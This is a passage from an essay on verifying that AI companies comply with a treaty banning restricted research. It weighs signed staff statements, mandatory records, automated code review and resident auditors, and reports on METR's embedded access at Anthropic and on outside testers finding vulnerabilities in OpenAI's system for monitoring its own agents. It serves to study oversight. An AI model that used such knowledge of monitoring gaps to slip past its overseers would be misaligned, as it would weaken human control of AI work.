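One option is for a company to regularly submit signed statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no restricted research is active or planned. This could help when managers don't know about a project because they have never asked. Scher bases the idea on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies must personally certify financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention, which makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know.

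Scher concedes that a highly competent adversary could defeat the signed statements. If five of 1,000 staff know about Heron, five signatories chosen at random have about a 2.5% chance of including one of them. A company that chose its own signatories could pick five who don't know about Heron, and all five would sign in good faith. The statements would be more useful if inspectors picked the signatories and each signatory listed what she had checked and which projects she had been unable to check.

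Educating researchers about the rules would help those who can see the work but don't realise it is forbidden. A programmer who has learned what a restricted training method looks like might recognise one in a colleague's code. Scher notes that education is relatively cheap and would strengthen both whistleblowing and signed statements. But it can't help people recognise work they never see, and newly trained staff may mistakenly report lawful projects more often.

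Mandatory records would make up for what people have forgotten or never read. Scher's examples include meeting notes, code changes and the work that chips have done. For research done by agents, the transcripts would matter at least as much. He also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code. A file altered later would no longer match its entry. The ledger would not expose code that the company never entered, which could include Heron's repository. Interviews could reveal some of that code, for example if the programmer mentions a repository that isn't in the ledger.

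Automated code review could find restricted work that no person at the company has read. Scher would have an AI system screen all research and product code, and possibly experiment logs. The busy engineer's colleague reviewed 300 lines, but this system would read all 6,000 that her agents wrote, including the training method. It could report the violation without showing the inspector the rest of the code. It would be less useful for the programmer's data routine, which looks the same whether it benefits customers or the Heron team. Like the ledger, it depends on the company submitting everything.

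Resident auditors could help when staff don't know that a project exists, because they can move between teams that aren't allowed to talk to each other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who attended meetings in several departments might connect the technician's bookings with the engineer's unexplained model without formal interviews. But she can't follow everything at a large company, and she depends on the company to let her into the relevant meetings.

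### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced an arrangement close to resident auditing on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

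Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI has tried a smaller arrangement, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its own agents. METR reported on 22 October that the two had found new vulnerabilities. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings.

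Until shortly before these announcements, the companies and evaluators were arguing about who would control publication. In September Dario Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the description did not apply to all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

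The companies also feared that evaluators might take secrets to their rivals. Under one proposal, company employees would watch the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for staff to speak to them freely. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. A similar rule in a treaty would weaken inspections, because inspectors judge whether a company's secrecy is unusual partly by comparing the company with its competitors.

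Evaluators who need a company's permission to return may also soften what they write. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had partly shaped how they drafted and redacted the report. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. A treaty inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

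Many evaluators still have much less access than METR. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They add that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. A treaty that used the same word would leave inspectors to argue over its meaning at every company.

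Six people is also a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell may have a business interest in calling for more auditing, but his concern is reasonable given the amount of work. About 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, or 5,000 for each of the six people. They would need software to read the transcripts, and help from staff in deciding where to look.

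METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with their staff. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, wants companies to set clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. Such rules would help honest staff, but could also prevent them from discussing the most important subject. Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures, for example, would probably cover efficiency gains like the ones Amodei described in 2023. If a treaty inspector working under the same rule asked why the small model was so cheap to train, an engineer who knew might have to refuse to answer, whether the reason was an ordinary trade secret or restricted research.
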